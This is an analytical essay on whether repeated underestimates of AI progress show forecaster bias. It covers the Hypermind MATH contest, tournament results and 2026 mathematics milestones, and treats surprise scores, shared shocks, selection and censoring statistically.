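# How much evidence of forecaster bias is there in a few correlated AI surprises?

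## What would it mean for forecasters to be biased about AI progress?

A forecast of AI progress is a checkable prediction of what AI systems will do and when. Examples include the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by next June, or the year in which an AI first wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers, professional forecasters and the crowds on forecasting websites have made many such forecasts, usually as probabilities, and progress in games, language, mathematics and coding has often been faster than they predicted. Repeated underestimates look like a habit of expecting too little. The strength of the evidence for this habit depends on whether the misses are separate events or one event measured several times.

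One miss came from a contest that a machine-learning research group opened on the forecasting platform Hypermind in August 2021. Forecasters were asked to predict the best AI score, as of 30 June 2022, on a set of hard mathematics problems called MATH. The best score when the contest opened was 6.9%. According to *AI forecasting one year in*, the organiser's review of the results, the forecasters' point estimate was 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution.

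One explanation is that these forecasters habitually expect too little of AI. If so, they will do it again next year, and anyone who uses their forecasts should adjust them upward. The other explanation is that they interpreted the evidence available in 2021 about as well as anyone could, and then something happened that the evidence did not indicate. The organiser leaned toward this view, partly because a separately paid forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, also missed. The actual result, 50.3%, was at about the 75th percentile of what Samotsvety expected for 2026, four years later. That makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against a habitual bias, since good forecasters can share one. Luck also played some part. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the miss much smaller.

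### Reading a surprise off a forecast

Comparing misses on different questions takes a common unit. The surprise on a question, written y, is the outcome minus the forecast's median, in units of the forecast's own spread:

y = (outcome − median) / spread

The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The spread is one standard deviation of the forecast distribution. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the forecaster puts about 68% probability on the outcome being within one spread of the median.

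In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that the best AI completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median for the end of 2026 as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The median is 1.6 times the 20th percentile, and the 80th percentile is 1.67 times the median. These ratios are nearly equal, so a logarithmic scale is the natural choice. On a bell curve, the 20th and 80th percentiles each lie 0.84 standard deviations from the median, so one standard deviation is ln(40/15) / (2 × 0.84) = 0.58, or a factor of about 1.8 in hours.

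By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. An outcome of 100 hours would be a large surprise, with y = ln(100/24) / 0.58, or about 2.4. But in November, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's updated chart put the best models at tasks of about a human work week. If that means 40 hours, y is about 0.9, and a well-calibrated forecaster underestimates progress by at least that much about one time in five. A miss that seems like a serious error can therefore be fairly ordinary in units of y. The 0.9 figure is rough because the year has a few weeks to run and METR has changed its set of tasks.

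We can also express y as a percentile, the share of the forecast's probability at or below the outcome. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform (*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, 2022). For a bell-shaped forecast, y = 0 is the 50th percentile, y = 0.84 the 80th and y = 1.64 the 95th. Eli Lifland, who entered the Hypermind contest, thought the MATH result would very likely have landed above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible entry form, so his y was probably more than 1.64. Forecasts of dates convert in the same way. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* records that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, so the surprise was about 2.0 for the superforecasters and 1.4 for the experts.

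Faster AI progress means a higher number on some questions, such as those about benchmark scores, and a lower number on others, such as those about dates or perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text). Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, therefore reversed the questions on which lower numbers meant faster progress. If the median forecast of perplexity is 20, the spread is 4 and the outcome is 14, the surprise y is −1.5 before the reversal and +1.5 after it. A positive y then always means that AI moved faster than the forecast, provided the question measures AI progress at all. Prieto doubted that some of the tournament's questions did, such as those about supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

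### The parts of a surprise

A surprise can come from three places, and the rest of the argument depends on keeping them apart:

y = b + s + u

Directional bias, b, is the part that would recur, on average, if the same forecasters faced many independent periods. It is the habit. The shared shock, s, is an unforeseen development that moves the outcomes of many questions in one period the same way, such as a new training method that lifts scores in mathematics, coding and language together. Question-specific error, u, is whatever remains: a result that appears on the closing day, a benchmark with flawed problems, noise in the measurement. (METR's estimate of about 12 hours came with a 95% interval running from 5.3 to 66.)

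A forecast round is a set of forecasts made at about the same time and judged over the same period, so they all share the same s. Here is an invented forecaster with a mild bias (b = 0.2) in two rounds of three questions each.

| Round | Question | b | s | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | C | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | D | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
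| 2 | E | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | F | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An observer sees only the last column, so after round 1 they cannot tell how much of the surprise came from b and how much from s. The average surprise is 0.9 and all three misses are on the fast side, which looks like a strong habit, and b = 0.9 with s = 0.2 would indeed have produced exactly the same three numbers as the values in the table. Adding questions to round 1 does not help. With a hundred of them, the u's would roughly cancel and the average would settle near b + s = 1.1, so the observer would know the sum very precisely but still not know how it divides between b and s. Round 2 helps because s takes a new value.

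Real shocks fit the formula less neatly. In the Hypermind round, scores on MATH and on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) rose much faster than forecast, and scores on a video benchmark rose somewhat faster. Scores on a benchmark of robustness to deliberately misleading images rose somewhat slower than forecast. It is more natural to read this as a shock to language models that didn't affect the image test, though the formula can also account for the slow result with a large negative u.

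Whether a cause belongs under b or s depends on what forecasters could have known. If computing power grows steadily and forecasters ignore that publicly known growth year after year, the resulting errors are bias. If the growth speeds up once, for reasons nobody could have known, the same kind of error is a shared shock. Economists draw a similar line when they test whether a forecaster's errors were predictable from what the forecaster knew, an approach Runkle and Keane explain in *Are Economic Forecasts Rational*.

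### Bias, overconfidence and plain inaccuracy

Overconfidence means giving intervals that are too narrow on both sides. People can mistake it for bias when they mostly remember the misses on one side. For example, two forecasters might give bell-shaped forecasts with 90% intervals, so that 5% of outcomes should land above the interval and 5% below. The first has no directional bias but states a spread half as wide as it should be, so about 21% of outcomes land above the interval and 21% below. The second states the right spread but has b = 1, so about 26% land above and 0.4% below. The two would look nearly the same to someone who collected only the cases where AI beat the top of the interval, so distinguishing them requires also counting the outcomes that landed below it.

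Forecasters check for bias by plotting a histogram of the percentiles at which outcomes fell in their forecasts, over many questions. For a calibrated forecaster the histogram is flat, because outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution equally often. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, treats this as the most common working definition of calibration. If the forecaster's intervals are too narrow, too many outcomes fall at both ends and the histogram is U-shaped. If the forecaster is biased, too many fall toward one end. Bias and wrong spread can occur separately. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), two models of the 2016–2017 influenza season showed no apparent bias, but their forecasts were too spread out.

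The plot needs a fair number of outcomes, as *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) cautions, and many AI forecast rounds have only a handful of questions. Errors on forecasts from the same date may also be correlated, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes as a problem for a standard statistical test of flatness. In a single round with a large s, an unbiased forecaster will produce a badly tilted histogram.

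Overconfidence also inflates y directly, because the forecast's spread is the denominator. Hypermind's entry form limited how wide some forecasts could be, which may explain part of the surprise at the MMLU result. Lifland estimated about a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the form had let him widen it.

Forecasts are inaccurate when their errors are large, whichever direction the errors point. In the tournament that Prieto analysed, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, with an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's continuous questions (higher is better). Yet Prieto found no evidence of bias across the tournament's questions as a whole, partly because opposite errors cancelled out. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number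 of research papers. A value of b therefore means little unless we specify which class of questions it describes.

A second set of forecasts shows the difference in percentage points. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares outcomes with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the outcomes differed from the medians by +20, +12.6, +0.7 and −7.1 points. The average miss was about 10 points ignoring the signs and about +6.5 points keeping them, and only the second average bears on direction.

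### Why several misses can come at once

An unbiased forecaster's median prediction will prove too slow about half the time. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that when experts predict an AI milestone at 50% confidence, the date is about as likely to be too early as too late. The experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. One forecast that proves too slow is therefore almost no evidence that a forecaster is habitually too slow. We can learn more from a very large miss, like the one on MATH, but it may reflect s, u, or a spread that was too narrow.

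If the questions were independent, ten misses in the same direction would be much harder to attribute to chance. An unbiased forecaster would underestimate progress on all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

The questions in one round are correlated, meaning that the surprise on one helps to predict the surprise on another. The error correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this relationship. It ranges from 0, where the surprise on one question doesn't help to predict another in the same round, to 1, where the surprises are identical. If the forecaster has no bias and ρ = 0.5, an observer who learns that one question came in at y = 1 should expect about y = 0.5 on the next.

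Suppose the unbiased forecaster answers ten questions with ρ = 0.5, so that s and u vary equally widely. Each surprise is s + u, so all ten are positive exactly when −s is smaller than every u. The ten u's and −s are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, and each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that all ten surprises are positive is 1 in 11. At ρ = 1 it is 1 in 2, because the ten surprises are identical.

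Forecasters face this problem as new models come out. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post on software engineering from an AI safety organisation, reports that two new models performed well above expectation. This at first seemed little reason to revise expectations, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Then at least one of the next models also exceeded expectation. Whether that is a second observation or part of the first depends on how much the models have in common.

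### From a run of misses to a belief about bias

A prior is what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the data, including how uncertain they are. A posterior is what they should believe afterwards. They get from the prior to the posterior by working out how probable the data would be under each possible value of the quantity, then shifting belief toward the values that make the data more probable.

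Consider an observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that a group of forecasters has no bias (b = 0) or a large one (b = 1), and who assumes that their spreads are otherwise right. If one question comes in at y = 1, that result is 1.6 times as probable under b = 1 as under b = 0, so the probability of bias rises from 50% to 62%. Ten independent questions averaging y = 1 would be about 150 times as probable under b = 1, which would raise the probability of bias above 99%. If the ten questions come from one round with ρ = 0.5, the ratio is only 2.5 and the probability of bias is 71%, because a single shock could more easily have produced the same average.

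The two-value prior is a simplification, and the answer depends on it. An observer who began at 10% would end at about 22% after the same correlated round. For the actual record of AI forecasts, neither ρ nor a reasonable prior is known in advance. The average surprise in that record is b plus the average of the shocks plus the average of the question-specific errors. The question-specific errors tend to cancel over many questions, but the shocks cancel only over many rounds, and there have been few, so it is unclear how much of the average surprise is b.

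## Which AI forecasts fell short, and by how much?

The best-known misses come from games, language, school mathematics and research mathematics. Some forecasters gave a full probability distribution, while others gave only a date without saying how sure they were. A date alone shows how many years early an AI result came, but not how surprised the forecaster should have been, so some values of y below depend on an assumed spread.

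### Games

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the best players of the board game Go stayed well ahead of machines for nearly two decades more. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told *Wired* that a computer would beat a top professional without a handicap in "maybe ten years". He added that he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that year in *Superintelligence* that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate.

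AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016, 22 months after Coulom's remark.

The forecast was ten years and the win took about two, but neither man stated a spread, so measuring the surprise means assuming one. If Coulom meant ten years as his median and thought that every year carried the same chance of a computer win until one happened, the probability of waiting longer than t years is (1/2)^(t/10). The probability of a win within 22 months is then 1 − (1/2)^(1.83/10), or about 12%, which corresponds to a surprise of about y = 1.2. The true surprise is probably larger, because Go programs were improving gradually and an early win would have seemed less likely than a later one. These figures are rough because they rest on an offhand answer to a journalist.

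Surveys can't add to the evidence on Go. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, after the match, when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence looked back at the answers in 2023 and judged them reasonably well calibrated overall. Progress in language, including programming, had been faster than the researchers expected. Progress in robotics and game-playing had been slower, so on games other than Go they tended to err in the opposite direction.

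### Language and school mathematics

The language milestones in the 2016 survey included writing high-school essays, and researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by 2026. When the surveyors asked again in mid-2022, researchers still thought AI was years away from writing an essay for a high-school history class. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write one, as Planned Obsolescence points out.

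The 2016 answer of ten years was therefore about three years too long. If we again assume a steady yearly chance, a forecaster with a ten-year median gives about a 37% chance of success within the roughly six and a half years it took, and y is only about 0.3. The 2022 answer was much further off in proportion to its length, since the researchers expected to wait years and the wait lasted months.

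The 2021 benchmark forecasts are easier to judge because the forecasters gave probability distributions and the outcomes are scores. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran the Hypermind contest, which asked forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. It offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The famous misses were on two of the four.

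MMLU takes its multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for graduate-school admission. Guessing earns about 25%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 44%. MATH consists of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians, and they are not multiple-choice. The computer-science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. The people who built MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms.

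For June 2022, the forecasters predicted a top score of 57.1% on MMLU, and the best model reached 68%, a gain of 24 points instead of the expected 13. On MATH, they predicted 12.7% and the best model reached 50.3%, a gain of 43 points instead of the expected 6. They had expected models to pass 50% on MATH in 2025, three years later than it happened.

The MATH miss is hard to express in units of y. Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely. If that means a 5% chance, then 20% was their 95th percentile, and a bell-shaped forecast centered on 12.7% had a spread of (20 − 12.7)/1.64, or about 4.5 points. The surprise is then (50.3 − 12.7)/4.5, or about 8.

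Percentage points may be the wrong scale for a score that starts near zero. On a log-odds scale, where a score p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), the median is −1.93, the 95th percentile is −1.39 and the outcome is 0.01. The spread is 0.33, so the outcome is about 6 spreads above the median (y ≈ 6).

Neither number is a believable measure of how strange the event was. Under a bell curve, a surprise of 6 or more has a probability of about one in a billion. It is far more likely that the stated distribution was too narrow, or that the forecasters' real beliefs had fatter tails than a bell curve. "Extremely unlikely" might also mean less than 5%, which would make y even larger. This y has to be limited somehow before it is averaged with the others, because otherwise this one question will determine the result.

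Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. The colleagues left no dated predictions, so his impression is our only evidence of what they expected. The forecasts he registered in mid-2022 for the following summer came much closer on both benchmarks.

### Four questions from the 2022 tournament

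The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June 2022, when the first Hypermind questions closed, until October. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, the 169 participants included superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records, and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

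By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. Four were about what AI systems could do: the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), and the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened and the corresponding surprise.

| Question | Superforecasters | y | Domain experts | y |
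|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 1.32 | 21.4% | 0.79 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 1.46 | 25% | 0.67 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.84 | 43.5% | 0.16 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 2.00 | 8.6% | 1.37 |
| Average | 9.7% | 1.40 | 24.6% | 0.75 |

The values of y are based on reading each percentage as the chance of at least as much progress as occurred. That is the natural reading for the Olympiad question, which is about a date, but it is less certain for the three benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the figures in its summary as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which could also mean the probability of a range of scores around the result. In that case, the chance of doing at least that well would usually have been higher than the figure in the table, and the surprise smaller.

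On the first reading, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would average about 50% over many independent questions. The superforecasters' average was 9.7%. The domain experts' average was also low, at 24.6%, but most of their individual misses were modest, and their 43.5% on QuALITY was barely a miss. Steinhardt thought in 2023 that the machine-learning researchers in the tournament had done reasonably well on MATH and MMLU.

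Both groups faced the same four outcomes, so the gap of 0.65 between their average surprises comes entirely from their forecasts, not from any unforeseen development in AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the gap doesn't mean that the experts were better forecasters in general. Both groups expected too much of climate technology.

### Research mathematics

The largest miss, measured in years, is about unsolved problems in mathematics. It comes from a later edition of the same researcher survey, which the research project AI Impacts runs. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates the survey to December 2024 and gives a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. The Millennium Prize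 problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the time of the survey.

Whether and when AI met this milestone depends on its wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the wording for the 2023 edition, in which the AI starts from a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium problems. The AI can choose among many targets, which makes the milestone easier to reach than a proof of any particular conjecture. The researchers estimated when the task would be "feasible", which the surveyors defined to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If the 2024 edition kept that definition, a solution in the autumn of 2026 means that the milestone was already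 feasible at some point in 2025.

The median could also be quite different from a typical researcher's own median. In the 2023 edition, each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the surveyors fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's pairs. They then averaged the curves, and the median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the question. Half of the researchers were given probabilities and named the years by which they expected them to be reached, and the other half were given years and estimated the probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that the second form produced later dates. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the median wait was 17 years with the first form and 34 with the second, and the published figure gives the two equal weight. An effect of that size could move the mathematics forecast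 by many years, but it would still have been much too slow.

The 2023 researchers had put the same kind of milestone 27 years away, around 2050. They thought AI was 22 years away from proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals.

The outcomes came within a few months of one another in 2026. In September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. A week later, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration against the way the technology industry was treating mathematics, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each with a solution to a well-known open problem. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called the release possibly the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics.

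He had to reconsider within seven weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with one of the company's unreleased models. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and is itself a Millennium problem. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library confirmed a day later that the proof is correct.

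Someone could object that Alpöge helped with the Riemann proof. Häggström credits his "judicious and patient prompting", and several other milestones in the 2023 survey required the AI to work without further human input. If the mathematics milestone had the same condition, the Riemann proof might not meet it. Whether the milestone was met would then depend on how much help the AI had with the other problems, and with hundreds of solutions, it would be odd if none qualified.

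The median was about 30 years and the wait was under two, so the forecast missed by a factor of more than 15. Measured in y, the surprise is less dramatic and depends on the shape of the forecast. With a constant yearly chance and a 30-year median, the probability of success within two years is 1 − (1/2)^(2/30), or 4.5%, and y is about 1.7. If the laboratories could have done it by late 2025, after only one year, the probability falls to 2.3% and y is 2.0.

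A forecaster might instead have thought that AI needed two breakthroughs in a row, each with its own steady yearly chance. With the same 30-year median, the probability of both arriving within two years is only about 0.6%, which makes y about 2.5. The researchers' averaged curve probably put more weight on early dates, because the average includes the few respondents who expected success soon. A fair guess for the surprise is therefore about 2.

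Todd had given AI a 7% chance of a breakthrough of this kind by December 2027. It came more than a year before that deadline, so his surprise was at least 1.5. Members of a forecasting panel he had taken part in also set their forecasts for mathematics and coding benchmarks too low. A few people expected something like the events of 2026. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

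Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the announcement, forecasters still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 2035. If 2035 was their median and we again assume a steady yearly chance, they gave about a 0.15% chance to a proof within the week, and y is about 3. We should discount that figure heavily, because almost any sudden result looks extraordinary beside a forecast from the week before. The same forecasters would have looked better if they had been asked a year earlier about a proof by the end of 2026.

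The proof came only 16 months after the first Olympiad golds. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) suggests that the closest parallel to mathematicians' shock is what Go professionals went through after AlphaGo.

### The forecasts and results by area

| Area | Forecast date | Outcome date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games: Go | May 2014 | March 2016 | Coulom: maybe ten years | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
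| Language: school essays | May–June 2016 | Around the end of 2022 | AI researchers: 50% by 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write them |
| Language: MMLU | August–September 2021 | June 2022 | Hypermind: 57.1% | 68% |
| School mathematics: MATH | August–September 2021 | June 2022 | Hypermind: 12.7% | 50.3% |
| School mathematics: MATH | June–October 2022 | By mid-2025 | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | Score well above expectations |
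| Language: MMLU | June–October 2022 | By mid-2025 | Superforecasters 7.2%, experts 25% | Score well above expectations |
| Language: QuALITY | June–October 2022 | By mid-2025 | Superforecasters 20.1%, experts 43.5% | Score above expectations |
| School mathematics: Olympiad gold | June–October 2022 | July 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | AI reached gold-medal level |
| Research mathematics: famous open problem | December 2024 | September–November 2026 | AI researchers: median about 2054 | Navier–Stokes solved, Riemann hypothesis proved |
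| Research mathematics: Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Forecasters, as Yudkowsky reports: 2035 | Proved |

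## Is the list of surprises a fair sample of AI forecasts?

Most of the forecasts in that table are there because AI did better than someone expected, so they aren't a random sample. A list chosen this way can overrepresent faster-than-expected progress even if the forecasters have no bias. People retell the misses that make good stories, and question writers pick measures that are about to change. Forecasts of milestones that arrive early can also be scored years before forecasts of milestones that arrive late.

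### Misses that people retell

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, states that AI capabilities have consistently surprised experts for more than a decade. Its examples include the MATH and MMLU results of 2022 and the school essays. It describes the Hypermind contest as covering two benchmarks and omits the image test, on which progress was slower than forecast.

People also repeat some forecasters' results more than others'. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, looks back at Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. It rates the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself as the best calibrated and reports that the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. The comparison people usually quote, 12.7% against 50.3%, comes from the Hypermind forecasts.

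Selection can have a large effect. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters answer 100 independent questions, and a writer reports only the cases where y was above 1.5. About seven cases would qualify, with an average surprise of 1.9. A pool of 100 is plausible, since Metaculus alone had 259 questions about AI by 2021. This kind of selection could by itself produce surprises as large as those calculated earlier for Go (1.2), the Olympiad (2.0 for the superforecasters) and research mathematics (about 2). No plausible amount of selection among calibrated forecasts would produce the MATH result, a y of 6, but forecasts with much too narrow a spread could.

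*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated form of the same problem. Some researchers test how well language models forecast by generating questions from news reports after the events. The news mostly covers things that happened and rarely mentions unremarkable things that didn't.

### Measures that are about to move

People who build benchmarks want scores to have room to rise. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch. Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, suggests writing questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Scores that start this low can hardly fall, and they have tended to climb quickly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a reasoning benchmark as solved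 once a model reaches 80%, and by that standard at least one model family had solved nearly all of those released before 2025.

But a forecaster who knows how benchmarks are usually introduced and retired will predict this fast growth, and y will average zero. Forecasts will be biased only if forecasters expect a new benchmark to show the same progress as an ordinary task. That error would probably recur, but it would be about benchmarks, and it wouldn't show that the same people underestimate what AI can do in an office or a laboratory.

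Some benchmark builders keep only problems that current models fail. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* points out that this can make newer systems look further ahead of older ones than they are. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve half of a pool of 1,000 problems, with luck deciding which half. If the builder removes the 500 problems that A solved, A scores 0% on the rest and B scores about 50%. Real models tend to fail many of the same problems, which makes this false gap smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

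The choice of questions can also tilt results the other way. Dillon (2021) found in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* that performance on some tasks had improved less than the crowd expected because apparently nobody had tried. On another question, a system had met the technical conditions, but its makers hadn't submitted the work to a journal, which the question required. Slow results like these are weak evidence about AI, and people tend to forget them.

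### Milestones that are still open

We can fully score a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone only once AI reaches it. If AI gets there early, we learn the forecast's error that day, but if AI is slow, the question stays open and we know the error only in part (this is called censoring).

Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give probability distributions for the arrival dates of twenty milestones, and someone checks on a day by which each milestone had a 10% chance of arriving. About two will have arrived (20 × 0.10). Both arrived in the earliest tenth of their forecast distributions, so each has a y of at least 1.28. The average of the top tenth of a bell curve is 1.75. The other eighteen milestones can't count as late, because their median dates are still in the future. Anyone who scores only the milestones that have arrived will find two large misses out of two, both earlier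 than forecast.

We know only that y is below 1.28 for the eighteen open milestones. If the forecasters are calibrated, these eighteen surprises will eventually average about −0.195 and add up to about −3.5, which cancels the +3.5 from the two early arrivals.

The distortion fades as more of the dates come due. This is what the same calibrated forecasters would look like at later checks:

| Chance of arrival by the check date | Expected arrivals out of 20 | Average y of the arrivals |
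|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.75 |
| 25% | 5 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 18 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

The sample is most skewed for long-range forecasts. If the median forecast for a milestone is thirty years away, as it was for research mathematics in the 2024 survey, then for decades the forecast can be scored only if the milestone arrives early.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 random events, each with a deadline, and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each event happening in time. When Lehmann scored the settled questions before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. This error disappeared once every deadline had passed. Lehmann then took 2,018 questions that Metaculus had settled by August 2024 and found 35 whose deadlines had not yet passed, including whether the Taliban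 would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 are 1.7% of the sample, but including them raised the rate at which events happened, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect would presumably be larger in a collection of AI milestones, where distant deadlines are common.

Dillon ran into the problem in 2021 with 41 Metaculus questions about when AI developments would happen. Seven of the questions had resolved. Six of those seven developments came earlier than the crowd expected, and five of the six came before the date by which the crowd had given them a 25% chance of happening. This looks like a strong tendency to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Dillon then looked up how likely the crowd had thought each of the 41 questions was to resolve by that time.

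| Chance the crowd gave | Questions | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

In the first three rows, the crowd expected at least 5.75 arrivals (5 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25), and there were four. Commenters on one of the open questions suggested it should have counted as an arrival, which would make five. The last row is hard to judge because the crowd may have given some of those thirty questions 20% and others less than 1%. Overall, the crowd no longer appears to have underpredicted, and Dillon thought it had, if anything, been too confident that things would happen.

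The remedy is to score every question at a fixed date, including those whose milestones have not arrived. The evaluator adds up the probabilities that the forecasters gave to each milestone arriving by that date and compares the sum with the number of arrivals. In the invented example, the sum is 2 and two milestones arrived, so there is no sign of bias. Seven arrivals would be a sign of bias, because the chance of seven or more is about 0.2% if the forecasters are calibrated and the milestones are independent.

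This only works if the forecasters gave a distribution over dates, so Lehmann recommends collecting one. A single probability that something will happen before 2036 gives no probability for 2026. Lehmann and Paleka et al. both advise leaving such questions out until their deadlines pass, even if the event has already happened. Paleka et al. found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used test set had settled early.

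### How censoring affects the Olympiad miss

The Forecasting Research Institute could score the 2022 tournament's Olympiad question in 2025 only because AI had reached gold-medal level. The tournament's question about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI is still open. If AI had fallen short in July 2025, the Olympiad question would also be open and would not be averaged with the others.

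Censoring doesn't affect the tournament's three benchmark questions, because each benchmark has a best score on any given date whether or not AI has done well. On those three questions alone, the superforecasters' average surprise falls from 1.40 to 1.21 and the domain experts' from 0.75 to 0.54. Censoring therefore explains a modest part of the tournament's AI result.

Selection probably doesn't explain the Olympiad miss either. Superforecasters gave the outcome a 2.3% chance. If the tournament had included ten AI milestones, each with that chance, the probability of at least one arriving by 2025 would have been about 21%. With thirty, it would have been 50%, and the miss would be unremarkable. But many of the tournament's 172 questions weren't about AI, so it seems unlikely to have included thirty such milestones.

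Censoring could affect five of the ten forecasts in the earlier table: Go, the school essays, the Olympiad, the famous open problem and the Riemann hypothesis. These milestones made the list because they were reached. The other five forecasts are for benchmark scores on set dates, so censoring doesn't affect them, but retelling could still affect which ones made the list.

### What happened on whole sets of questions

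Few people have scored the forecasts for every question in a set, but those who have found much less bias than the list of famous misses suggests.

In a February 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Patrick Levermore checked how many of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers had arrived. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if a laboratory could reach it with up to a year of work, so arrivals by February 2023 are compared with the probabilities the researchers gave for the first five and a half years after the survey. Those probabilities add up to about 9 expected arrivals. Levermore judged that 10 milestones had arrived, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because many were hard to judge.

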